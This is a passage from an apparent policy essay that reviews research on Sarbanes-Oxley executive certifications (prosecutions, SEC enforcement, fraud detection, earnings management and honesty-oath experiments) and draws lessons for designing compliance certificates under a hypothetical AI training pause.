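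This precedent should worry anyone drafting a training pause more than Scrushy's acquittal does. Suppose a pause forbids training "a new frontier model", and a developer keeps training its existing model for six months under the old name. If a reasonable person could read "new model" as excluding further work on an old one, a court following the Wilmington Trust ruling would have to acquit the executive who certified compliance, even if that executive privately thought this was cheating. Accounting has had decades to settle what its terms mean, and the bank's officers still won because an instruction about overdue loans was unclear. AI training terms are much newer and change every year.

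### Why prosecutors prefer fraud charges

Prosecutors rarely use section 906, mainly because it seldom adds anything. A prosecutor who can prove that a finance chief knowingly published false accounts can usually convict him of securities fraud, and without proof that he knew will lose on both charges. After the Scrushy verdict, the securities litigator Timothy Hoeffner made this point in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, calling the certification count "just another variation on the basic charge the CEO committed fraud". Other litigators told the paper that if prosecutors had been able to bring the charge against WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers, whom a jury convicted, it would probably have added just one more guilty count.

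A section 906 charge doesn't lengthen sentences much either. Akin Gump's *Department of Justice has a big new stick* (2007) tried to explain why prosecutors had been slow to use section 1348, which carries up to 25 years. It argued that the federal sentencing guidelines, which largely determine how long a convicted person serves, do not distinguish between the various fraud statutes, so a higher maximum was not worth the risk of relying on an untested law. The argument should apply more strongly to section 906, which has a lower maximum. Smith faced up to 10 years for securities fraud and up to 10 for false certification, and was sentenced to 27 months in total.

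Fraud and conspiracy charges are also broader than a certification count, which concerns one report. The conspiracy count against Smith let prosecutors describe six years of meetings and false entries, and they can bring similar charges against accountants who never had to certify anything. In the Wilmington Trust case, the fraud counts could have gone to a second jury, unlike the certification counts.

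However, Steven Smith, a litigator quoted by The New York Sun, thought the charges against Scrushy had "all kind of blended together" in a 37-page verdict form. He expected prosecutors to learn to bring fewer counts, and suggested dropping money laundering and wire fraud. The certification question was fairly simple by comparison, so a prosecutor bringing only a few charges might sensibly keep it.

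Prosecutors sometimes decide not to bring criminal charges. David Cardona, a former FBI official who had overseen financial investigations, told the Wall Street Journal that the government became more cautious after a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge-fund managers in 2009. Officials began to doubt they could persuade a jury that a crime had occurred in a complex, technical financial case, and Cardona thought such matters were "better left to regulators". A trial over what a developer's chips had been running would be at least as technical.

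How far these reasons apply to AI depends on whether violating the pause is itself a crime. If Congress made prohibited training a crime with its own prison terms, a false-certification charge would probably be as redundant as it has been in accounting. If the pause were only a voluntary commitment, the false certificate could be the only crime a prosecutor could charge, and the low number of section 906 cases would be a poor guide to how often prosecutors would charge it.

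### Civil cases over section 302 certificates

The SEC rarely sues over false section 302 certificates, even though civil cases are easier to win than criminal ones. Steinberg and Steinberg's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), the first study of how the agency enforces the requirement, found that cases against chief executives and finance chiefs of companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies, were "nearly nonexistent". According to their summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against such officers at companies of any size from 2020 to 2024 under Rule 13a-14, which carries out section 302. Most of those officers worked at small companies. By comparison, the SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year and 583 in the next.

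In more than twenty years of Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC has apparently brought only one action based solely on a knowingly false certificate, and none based solely on a careless one. Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, reviewed five years of cases and similarly concluded that the agency was disinclined to act without an underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity.

Steinberg and Steinberg regard this as a deliberate policy of going easy on senior executives. They argue that the rule covers negligence, so the SEC could easily win cases against officers who signed without checking properly, but this is less certain than they suggest. In *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states recognized that the SEC can sue an officer under Rule 13a-14 for a false certification without a separate charge of fraud. But Judge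 Carlos Bea wrote separately that an inaccurate certificate is not necessarily a "false" one. He would hold officers liable only if they knew that the financial statement was false or were reckless about whether it was.

Bea's separate opinion does not bind other courts, so the question remains open. If he is right, a regulator enforcing a similar rule for a training pause could do little about an executive who signed in good faith after a cursory look at the computing records. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing a duty of reasonable inquiry into the pause law, with a civil fine for signatories who neglect it and prison only for those who lie.

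The SEC's settlements suggest that the certification claim has some use in bargaining, as a lesser charge that both sides can accept. The agency has settled many claims that accuse an officer only of negligence in certifying. According to Steinberg and Steinberg, an officer who fights instead of settling can expect to be accused of fraud. Settling a negligence claim without admitting anything is more attractive to an officer than defending a fraud case.

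### Does the charge help to win guilty pleas?

Defenders of section 906 can reply that conviction counts don't capture its value. A prosecutor can threaten a finance chief with an additional felony charge, drop it in return for a guilty plea to something else, and use his testimony against the chief executive. The certification charge would then not appear in the conviction statistics. The task force credited Sarbanes-Oxley with helping to secure convictions, and Plourd notes that more than 75% of the task force's cases ended in plea deals.

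That percentage is weak evidence, because the great majority of federal criminal cases of every kind end in guilty pleas. HealthSouth is more informative. Of the fifteen executives who pleaded guilty, only five had ever been finance chief, so at least ten had never had a certificate to sign. Fear of the ordinary fraud charges was evidently enough to make them plead guilty.

Smith's case is the best evidence that certification charges can induce executives to cooperate. He pleaded guilty to false certification and cooperated, and fourteen other executives pleaded guilty after him. But he also faced conspiracy and securities-fraud charges that together carried up to 15 years in prison, so the certification charge probably wasn't what persuaded him. His cooperation didn't lead to Scrushy's conviction either. Each plea deal gave the defense another witness it could accuse of lying to get a shorter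 sentence.

The sentencing guidelines weaken the reply further. An additional count for the same fraud may add very little to the punishment a defendant expects, and so give prosecutors little extra leverage in bargaining. A proper test would compare officers who signed certificates with colleagues who did much the same things but signed nothing, to see whether the signers pleaded guilty sooner or cooperated more. No such comparison seems to exist.

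The reply is more persuasive for a training pause that has no criminal penalties of its own. An engineer who helped with a forbidden run would then have little to fear from prosecutors unless he or she had signed something false. If the engineer had, prosecutors could use the threat of several years in prison to find out who ordered the run. This is an argument for requiring signatures from some of the staff who run the training as well as from the executives.

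## How often did the certifications bring fraud to light?

The certifications rarely brought fraud to light, as far as anyone has been able to count. The main study of how American corporate frauds come to light has no category for an officer who refused to sign a certificate or insisted on correcting one. Other researchers have compared officers' quarterly certificates with the fuller year-end tests of internal controls. In the largest of these comparisons, more than three-quarters of the companies that reported a material weakness at year-end had given no warning of it in the certificates.

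### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) draws its cases from the lawsuits that shareholders file when bad news hits a company's share price. It covers suits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. It excludes suits that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, along with some other doubtful cases. The remaining 216 alleged frauds include Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth. The paper counts them as alleged because such suits settle before a verdict.

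For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify the first person or body to start exposing the scandal, and they credit only that one. They credit Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the Enron whistleblower.

The company's own management or board came first in 64 cases, or 30%. For the other 152, the first to expose the fraud were:

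| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Stock-market analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 13% |
| News media | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| The SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Clients, competitors, law firms and shareholders | 17 | 11% |

The researchers would probably have counted a disclosure forced by an officer's refusal to sign among the 64 cases that management or the board revealed, since these include press releases and resignations. But they report that the vast majority of those cases coincided with a change of management or a financial crisis, and they don't mention certificates. In one episode that does look like a refusal, a newly appointed chief executive at a company called ICG resigned after a few months and forced the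 company to reveal its misconduct, apparently to protect his own reputation. The researchers found no subordinate who had done the same. A newcomer who inherits a fraud has little to hide and a lot to lose by signing for it, so a pause might benefit from changing its signatories every year or two.

Most of the sample dates from before August 2002, when certification began, so refusals to certify had little chance to appear in it. In the sample, auditors' share of the frauds exposed by someone other than management or the board rose from 6% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 24% after it, and the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. Employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, even though the Act gave whistleblowers new protection.

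Several things could explain the increase for auditors. The collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had frightened the profession, independent directors now chose the auditors, and the accounting firms were preparing for the audits of internal controls under section 404. Section 302 may also have helped, because it requires officers to tell the auditors about weak controls and fraud. All these changes came within about two years, and the researchers say they can't separate their effects.

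Short-sellers and analysts exposed 28% of the 152 cases. They work mostly from published accounts and industry trends, which would reveal little about a secret training run. A training pause would therefore have to depend more on employees, who have good information but poor incentives to report it. Of the employees who blew the whistle under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had had their duties significantly changed as a result.

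Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim 15–30% of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. There is no comparable figure for certifications. But about a third of the employees who came forward seem to have done so to avoid legal liability, and that motive would be stronger for engineers who had to sign certifications about a training run.

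### How much fraud stays hidden

These shares describe only the frauds that somebody caught. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used Andersen's collapse to estimate how many nobody catches. After November 2001 Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, while reporters, investors and short-sellers searched them for the next Enron. Other companies got much less of this attention. The researchers assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups beforehand, and checked this against eight measures of misconduct from 1998 to 2000. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny uncovered every existing fraud at Andersen's former clients. The detection rate in normal times is then a ratio:

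detection rate = share of other companies where a fraud came to light ÷ share of former Andersen clients where one did

If frauds came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, for example, the detection rate would be one-third. The estimates ran from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition of fraud, and the researchers' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true rate is probably lower, because even intense scrutiny must have missed some frauds. The researchers conclude that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. *Fraud Power Laws*, a more recent study of misstatements, cites an estimate by Zakolyukina (2018) that between 10% and 22% of companies misreport each year.

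The frauds in the Andersen comparison began before the certification requirement, so they can't show whether certification later raised the detection rate. But new auditors and a hostile press found roughly three times as much fraud as the usual arrangements did. A pause regulator might get a similar effect by replacing a developer's auditor at short notice.

### What officers certified and what the year-end tests found

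Few companies are caught committing fraud, so researchers have tested certificates mainly on a more common problem, material weaknesses in internal controls. Nobody outside the company checks the quarterly section 302 statements about controls, but the year-end section 404 report follows a documented test. Companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares also need an auditor's opinion. If the annual report discloses a material weakness that none of that year's quarterly reports mentioned, either the weakness was new or the officers had missed it, played it down or kept quiet about it.

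*Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures* (Belina, 2018) compared 36,627 annual reports from 2004 to 2016 with the quarterly reports that preceded them. Larger companies disclosed a material weakness at year-end in 1,146 of the annual reports, and in 893 of those cases (78%) the quarterly reports had contained no warning. Smaller companies, which Belina included from 2007, did so in 744 annual reports, 575 of them (77%) without warning. Belina counted a company as having given warning if it had mentioned even one of the weaknesses beforehand. The table also includes results from two earlier studies that Belina describes, Hermanson and Ye (2009) and Munsif, Raghunandan and Rama (2013).

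| Study | Companies with a year-end weakness | Period | Share that had warned in a quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermanson and Ye | 451 larger companies | First year of section 404 | 27% |
| Munsif and colleagues | Larger companies | 2007 | 43% |
| Munsif and colleagues | Larger companies | 2008 | 41% |
| Munsif and colleagues | Smaller companies | 2007 | 20% |
| Munsif and colleagues | Smaller companies | 2008 | 56% |
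| Belina | 1,146 reports by larger companies | 2004–2016 | 22% |
| Belina | 744 reports by smaller companies | 2007–2016 | 23% |

Belina's figures are lower than most of the others, perhaps because he left out companies that had reported a weakness in either of the two previous years. Those companies already knew where their problems were and should have found it easier to give a warning. Still, the overall share for 2004 to 2016 does not suggest that officers improved much on the first year's 27%.

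Some of the surprises have innocent explanations. A weakness can arise in the last quarter, or officers can judge a problem to be a "significant deficiency", a lesser category that companies do not have to make public, before the auditor decides it is material. Belina thinks such disagreements could explain many of the surprises in the early years, when nobody was sure how to tell the two categories apart. But Hermanson and Ye also found that warnings were rarer at companies that later sold shares to raise money or whose chief executive also chaired the board, and more common at companies that had changed finance chiefs. Honest disagreements over definitions would not obviously produce that pattern, so some officers were probably choosing what to disclose.

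At smaller companies, no auditor had to give an opinion on the controls, so the year-end report was management's own. Surprises were still as common as at larger companies. Officers had certified their controls for three quarters and then contradicted themselves after running their own test. The auditor of the accounts may have prompted some of these admissions, but much of the difference seems to have come from testing the controls properly for the first time that year. For a training pause, this is an argument for a real test of the computing records before every signature, since a developer could finish a training run lasting several months before an annual test found it.

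Auditors seem to find most control deficiencies. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) studied deficiencies that companies had not repaired by the end of the year and found that auditors had detected about three-quarters of them, usually by testing the controls. This figure somewhat overstates the auditors' share, because a company that spots a problem early has time to repair it, and repaired deficiencies aren't counted.

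Officers also gained little by warning early. Belina found that companies with a material weakness were more likely to lose their finance chief than companies with a clean report, but the chance was about the same whether or not the officers had warned early. The companies that warned also paid higher audit fees.

### What the year-end reports missed

The section 404 reports also missed many weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority of these companies had acknowledged the weaknesses that existed while their accounts were wrong, and the proportion fell over the years. Companies that needed outside capital, as AI developers do in large amounts, were less likely to report a weakness, which fits Hermanson and Ye's finding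 about share sales.

According to the American Accounting Association, a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004, when the postponed section 404 reporting began, and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them had reported a material weakness before the restatement. Of the other 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak. So 30% of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness had done so before they restated their accounts.

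The companies that had disclosed weaknesses in their internal controls seem to have fared worse afterwards than those that had kept quiet about them. Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015) quotes the researchers' explanation that an earlier disclosure makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know about the problem. Congress wanted certification to make that claim harder, but this also gives a calculating officer a reason to say nothing. A pause law could counter that incentive by promising a lighter penalty to a signatory who reports a gap in the computing records before anyone else finds it.

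Most restatements correct mistakes rather than fraud. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* describes a study of fraud by Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis. They took about 14,000 audit opinions on the controls of large and midsized companies and checked whether a fraud emerged within the next three years. Of the 127 frauds they found, 36, or 28%, followed an auditor's report of a material weakness (CPA Practice Advisor (2017)). Ege considered this a useful early warning, and it is probably better than none. But the other 91 frauds came after auditors had found no material weakness, and most reports of a weakness were not followed by a fraud.

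These results allow a rough estimate of how often officers gave the first warning through their certificates. Auditors had reported a weakness before 28% of the frauds. At larger companies, between 22% and 43% of year-end weaknesses followed a warning from officers in a quarterly report. If companies with a fraud were typical, officers would have given the first warning in about 6% to 12% of cases. This estimate combines studies with different samples. It may be too low because it leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness and repaired it before year-end, or too high because officers who were committing the fraud would have been less willing than others to disclose anything. Even when officers did give the first warning, they would have reported only that the controls were weak, and somebody else would still have had to find the fraud.

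### When the signatory is the wrongdoer

When a company is accused of accounting fraud, the chief executive or finance chief, the two officers Congress required to sign the certifications, is very often accused of taking part. Mark Beasley and three co-authors (2010) reviewed 347 alleged accounting frauds from 1998 to 2007 for COSO, which is sponsored by accounting organizations and publishes the usual framework for internal controls. The SEC had named one or both officers as involved in 89% of the cases, compared with 83% in an earlier review covering 1987 to 1997.

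The 89% figure needs some caution because it comes from cases that the SEC chose to pursue, and the agency may prefer cases in which it can name somebody senior. A fraud that a regional manager hid from headquarters may be corrected quietly and never counted. The figure also includes cases in which only one of the two officers was involved, so an innocent officer may have signed alongside a guilty one. But the innocent officer could object only if he or she knew of the fraud, and a guilty chief executive or finance chief is well placed to hide it.

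The same difficulty would arise under a training pause, perhaps more sharply. Few people other than a developer's chief executive and its head of research could order a large secret training run, and they are also the obvious people to sign the certifications. If they are guilty, their certifications may help a prosecutor later but will not expose the run. Employees who noticed the run but had no part in the decision would have to expose it.

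### Frauds that leave no record

All of these studies count only events that became public. Suppose a finance chief tells the chief executive that she will not sign for a false revenue figure, and the company corrects it before publishing. The certification requirement has worked as intended, but the company has no reason to restate its accounts, shareholders have nothing to sue over, and researchers will never find the case. Outsiders know that HealthSouth's finance chief briefly refused to sign only because the fraud came out later and he testified.

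Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they observe neither the frauds that nobody catches nor those that a company stops early, and they think their figures vastly understate how much boards and internal controls prevent and correct. In a later paper, they calculate that the whole Act would justify its costs of about $19.9 billion a year if it stopped fraud from starting at one large company in a hundred, a tenth of the usual number. An effect of that size could easily exist without showing up in any count of who exposed each fraud.

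Belina's data partly show how often companies corrected problems. In 325 of the larger companies' annual reports and 139 of the smaller companies', management reported no material weakness at year-end although the officers had disclosed one in an earlier quarter. The companies had apparently fixed these weaknesses by then. Officers disclosed material weaknesses in quarterly reports in 886 of the 36,627 company-years, or about 2.4%, including cases in which the weakness was still there at year-end. Certification therefore did bring some bad news out early. These figures don't show how many of the weaknesses would have led to fraud, or how many of the companies would have disclosed them without having to certify.

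Some late filings might reflect refusals, since an officer who will not sign can hold up the report. Belina found that audits took longer to finish at companies with material weaknesses, and that the delay was more likely when the weakness came as a surprise. But an auditor who has just discovered a serious problem needs more time anyway, so the delays are weak evidence of disputes over signing. A pause law could make refusals easier to study by requiring developers to record every one, including refusals by junior staff and those that ended when the company corrected its statement, and to show the record to the independent auditor.

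## Did having to sign make executives more honest?

Executives reported profits more cautiously in the first years after 2002, but researchers have not been able to show that signing certificates was the reason. New audits, heavier penalties and the scandals themselves also encouraged caution during those years. Research on how investors reacted to the sworn statements of August 2002 avoids some of this confusion, as do experiments by psychologists and economists on whether people lie less after taking an oath or signing their names.

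### How investors reacted to the sworn statements

Investors can't observe an executive's honesty, but they should pay more for a company whose accounts they trust. If the sworn statements made accounts more believable, share prices should have risen when officers filed them. Researchers look for such a rise with an event study. They work out how a company's shares normally move with the market, then calculate how far the shares departed from that pattern on the day in question:

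abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement that day

For example, if a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, but falls only 0.7% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is +0.5%. Researchers then average the abnormal returns of many companies, so unrelated news about individual companies largely cancels out.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem applied this method to 688 large companies whose officers had to file by 14 August. They found no significant price reaction when officers certified, and none around 15 August at the companies whose officers had missed the deadline. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007). *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding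 Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) supports him, reporting that all the non-certifiers were either in bankruptcy proceedings or having well-publicized trouble with their accounts.

Investors also had good reason to expect that nearly everyone else would sign, and an expected signature can't move a share price much. If investors thought a signature was 98% likely and that a failure to sign would cut the share price by 20%, the shares would trade about 0.4% below their full value beforehand (2% of 20%). The signature would then restore that 0.4%. Shares often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason.

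Griffin and Lont (2003) thought averaging could hide the price reaction. Certification might be good news for one company and bad news for another, and a 2% rise and a 2% fall average to zero. So they measured the size of each move, ignoring its direction, and compared it with the company's usual moves and with its moves around similar filings in earlier years. Prices moved more than usual when the SEC's order took effect, when Congress passed the Act and when companies first filed their certificates. Griffin and Lont also criticized an early version of the Bhattacharya study for including the event days in its measure of normal volatility, which makes an unusual day harder to detect.

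These criticisms are reasonable, but larger price moves don't show that investors trusted the accounts more. Griffin attributed the moves to investors' uncertainty, and possibly confusion, about what certification and the rest of the Act would cost. He told the SEC that if the extra volatility persisted, American companies might have to pay more to raise capital.

Two other studies did find that share prices rose. In *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), Chang and colleagues expected certification to reassure investors and found positive abnormal returns, on average, at companies whose officers certified. Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 40 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Their shares gained 0.2% to 0.3% on the day they certified, which was not statistically significant. But the first two to certify, on 31 July, gained more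 than 2%, and those that had not yet certified also rose that day, by about 0.5% to 0.75%. Hirtle suggests that the first two certificates persuaded investors that the others would follow. When she added each company's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day, the total was between 0.85% and 1%, which was statistically significant.

The two-day total depends heavily on 31 July, the day after President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so it could reflect the Act rather than the certifications. Hirtle partly addresses this by looking at the 25 next-largest banks, which the SEC's order did not cover. The Act applied to listed companies of every size, yet these banks' shares showed no significant reaction on 31 July or on the days when the larger banks certified. She also repeated the calculation for the 15 banks that did not file a quarterly report on the day they certified,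 and found gains at least as large.

Banks may have reacted more than other companies because outsiders find it hard to judge what their loans are worth. Within Hirtle's sample, the gains were larger at banks with more risky lending, more assets they could quickly swap for others, and credit ratings on which the agencies disagreed. Outsiders seem to value a signature more when they have little other information, and they know very little about what an AI developer's chips are doing.

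However, none of these studies could have shown that executives became more honest. The sworn statements mostly covered reports that companies had published before their officers heard of the order. A false certificate could also reassure investors, and HealthSouth's two top officers signed one on the day of the main deadline. Share prices would be an even poorer guide to honesty under a training pause. A developer's shareholders might profit from a secret training run, so proof that the company had obeyed the pause could lower its share price.

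### How the accounts changed after 2002

To see whether executives behaved differently, researchers have to look at the accounts themselves. A company's profit is not the same as the cash it takes in. If it delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the accountants count the sale in December. Such adjustments are called accruals. Many of them require judgment, for instance about how many customers will never pay, and managers can use that judgment to move profit up or down. Researchers call this earnings management, and they estimate it in two steps:

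total accruals = profit − cash flow from operations

discretionary accruals = total accruals − the accruals predicted for such a company

The prediction is based on the company's sales growth and fixed assets, compared with others in its industry that year. Large discretionary accruals can have an innocent explanation. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, read the accounts of 12 companies with very large figures and found mainly write-offs, restructurings, mergers and rapid growth. But the measure is also high for real offenders. All but one of the companies in the big accounting scandals had discretionary accruals near the top of the range.

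Cohen and colleagues calculated discretionary accruals for 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. These accruals grew steadily, jumped in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly from 2002. Most of the fall was in accruals that raised profit, as one would expect if executives had become afraid of overstating it.

Managers can also raise profit through real earnings management, which means changing how they run the business rather than how they account for it. They can cut research or advertising, offer discounts that bring next quarter's sales forward, or have a factory make more than it can sell, which spreads its fixed costs over more units and makes each one look cheaper. In an earlier survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target, and 55% said they would delay a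 new project.

Real earnings management increased after the Act. Cohen and colleagues looked closely at companies that had only just met a target, for example by beating analysts' forecasts by a cent a share or less. After 2002, these companies relied less on accruals and more on changes to the business than similar companies had before. Auditors and regulators are much more likely to question suspicious accruals than a decision to spend less on advertising. An executive who makes such a cut can also sign both certificates truthfully, although investors may be just as badly misled about the company's performance.

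A training pause would risk a similar shift. Executives afraid to certify a forbidden training run might put the same effort into work the pause happened to allow. Nobody would have to lie, but the pause would achieve less than intended.

The shift is less certain than its wide citation suggests. In Cohen and colleagues' data, the combined measure of real earnings management was already above its trend in 2000 and 2001, before anyone had to certify. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) tried to replicate the study in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* They supported many of its conclusions but found that the trends depended on some choices of method, and that firms' tendency to substitute one kind of manipulation for the other was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* disputes the shift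 altogether. It finds that both kinds of earnings management fell at first, and that accrual manipulation later returned to its old level while real earnings management stayed lower.

If accrual manipulation did return to its old level, it is hard to credit the certificates with the earlier fall, because executives still had to sign every quarter under the same threat of prison. But the memory of Enron had faded, and executives had had time to notice how rarely prosecutors charged anyone with false certification.

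### Caution and honesty

In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (2006), Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou looked for a different sign of changed behavior, more conservative reporting, which means recognizing bad news sooner than good news. They found that after the Act, discretionary accruals were lower and companies recorded losses more quickly than gains. They linked the change to both the Act and the certification requirement.

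Conservative accounts aren't necessarily honest. A company can exaggerate its expected losses in a good year, then reverse the exaggeration to make a bad year look better. Zhou (2008), in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, acknowledged that more conservative reporting could be consistent with more earnings management. Frightened signatories would also be likely to report conservatively, because investors and prosecutors seldom pursue an executive for making a company look worse than it is. Under a training pause, this caution would be fairly harmless to the public. An executive who was unsure whether a run was allowed would cancel it, and the developer would bear most of the loss.

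### Separating the signature from everything else

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because too much changed at once. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that research on the cause was weak. The Act covered all large listed companies, so researchers had no comparable group of exempt companies. The stock exchanges changed their rules at about the same time, and investors had become more suspicious. The Act's provisions also reinforced one another, so even if the Act caused the improvement, nobody can tell how much of it came from the certificates.

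Executives' pay also makes the Act's effect harder to isolate. Cohen and colleagues found that the jump in accrual manipulation in 2000 and 2001 disappeared once they took account of executives' stock options, which by 2001 made up as much as 45% of their compensation. Executives with a lot of options gain from a high share price in the short term. The link between options and inflated profits weakened after the Act, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that one reason might be the rule requiring officers to repay bonuses after a restatement. They do not attribute the fall in manipulation to the Act alone.

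The SEC's order of June 2002 created a comparison group for about two months, because smaller companies did not have to certify until the permanent rule took effect. Two months is long enough to study share prices, as Hirtle did with her 25 smaller banks, but much too short to see a change in how executives prepare accounts.

The section 404 audits offer a better comparison, because companies below the $75 million threshold were exempt. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study by Iliev (2010) of companies just above and just below that threshold. Officers in both groups had to sign certificates, but in 2004 only those above it also had to have their companies' controls tested and audited. The audited companies reported significantly lower discretionary accruals, so the audits seem to have changed behavior at companies whose officers were already signing. They also raised audit fees at these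 small companies by 86%.

Dutch rules required officers to certify their companies' controls but did not require an auditor to check them. Companies could comply or explain why they had not. In a study by Van de Poel and Vanstraelen (2011) that Coates and Srinivasan summarize, the companies that complied had fewer abnormal accruals in 2004 and 2005. Among companies that explained instead, how much they explained was unrelated to their accruals.

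The Dutch result is encouraging, but companies chose whether to comply, and those with cleaner accounts had less to fear. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) has the same problem. It finds that companies whose officers certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their profits, and suggests that compulsory certification may make the remaining companies more credible. That doesn't follow, because if honest executives are the ones who volunteer, forcing the others to sign may only add signatures from less honest people. A voluntary certificate under a training pause could still be informative, because outsiders would learn which developers were unwilling to give one.

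In a 2005 survey of finance chiefs at large companies, only 33% agreed that Sarbanes-Oxley had reduced fraud, though 83% agreed that it had increased investors' confidence.

### Finance chiefs under pressure

Certification might still help a finance chief who doesn't want to cheat but has a boss who does. In *Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?* (2011), Mei Feng and three co-authors compared companies that the SEC had accused of manipulating their accounts with similar companies that it had not. Finance chiefs at the accused companies had no more to gain from a rise in the share price than those at the other companies, which suggests that they didn't cheat for money, and they were punished heavily when the SEC caught them. Chief executives at the accused companies did have more to gain than their counterparts, and they had more power within their companies. Feng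 and colleagues concluded that the finance chiefs had mostly given in to pressure.

Most of those frauds began before officers had to certify anything. In principle, certification could have made finance chiefs more willing to resist their bosses, because it put them at personal risk of prison. Coates and Srinivasan report one result consistent with this. Jiang, Petroni and Wang (2010) found that from 1993 to 2001, companies tended to have larger accruals when their top officers had stronger share-price incentives. From 2002 to 2006, this link disappeared for chief executives and reversed for finance chiefs. This is probably the most suggestive evidence that signing changed anyone's conduct, though it is open to the same objection as every other comparison of the years before and after 2002.

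Weston Smith of HealthSouth feared prison but signed anyway, which shows that the threat of punishment doesn't always stop an executive from certifying false statements. An engineer at an AI developer would usually have less power than a finance chief, and might have much of his or her wealth in company shares. Requiring the engineer's signature without protecting his or her job would mostly add a fear of legal penalties to the fear of being fired.

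### Experiments with oaths and signatures

Unlike studies of companies, experiments can isolate the effect of a promise, because the researcher decides at random who makes one. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Nicolas Jacquemet and three co-authors asked some participants to sign a solemn oath to tell the truth, then gave all of them a chance to earn money by lying. The oath cut lying by half when the instructions plainly called a false statement a lie, but had a weaker effect when the instructions were neutral. People under oath also took longer to decide whether to lie, which suggests that they took the oath seriously.

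A much larger test shows that an oath's wording matters. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. The researchers compared 21 oaths with no oath. Ten raised tax compliance significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no significant effect. The best oath nearly halved evasion. The experts who had proposed and selected the oaths could not reliably predict which would work best, so the drafters of a pause certificate would be wise to test several versions before writing one into law.

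The best-known study in this field turned out to contain fabricated data. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four co-authors reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and data on more than 13,000 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed first supposedly reported driving about 10% more miles, even though higher mileage would raise their premiums. Government agencies began to adopt the idea.

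In 2020 the same five researchers and two others published six new experiments with nearly 5,800 participants and found that signing first made no difference. They also released the insurance data. In August 2021, three behavioral scientists who run the blog Data Colada showed that the data could not be real. For example, the recorded mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, whereas most real drivers cluster around a typical distance and a few drive much farther. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

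The retraction removes the evidence about where to put a signature, but it has little bearing on whether to ask for one, because both groups in the study signed and differed only in when they did so. Oaths have better support, from Jacquemet and from Zickfeld's much larger sample.

Such results may not apply well to executives. Coates and Srinivasan mention a laboratory experiment on disclosure and fraud, and consider it "unclear at best" whether one can generalize from that kind of setting. Participants in oath experiments play for small sums, and nobody will sack them for telling the truth. Most of them decide alone, within minutes of giving their word. An executive at a listed company signs eight certificates a year in wording that never changes, often relying on statements from dozens of subordinates, and may have a fortune in shares at stake. Unlike the participants, the executive also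 faces prison for lying, so the experiments cannot show whether conscience and punishment together would have a larger or smaller effect than the one they measured.

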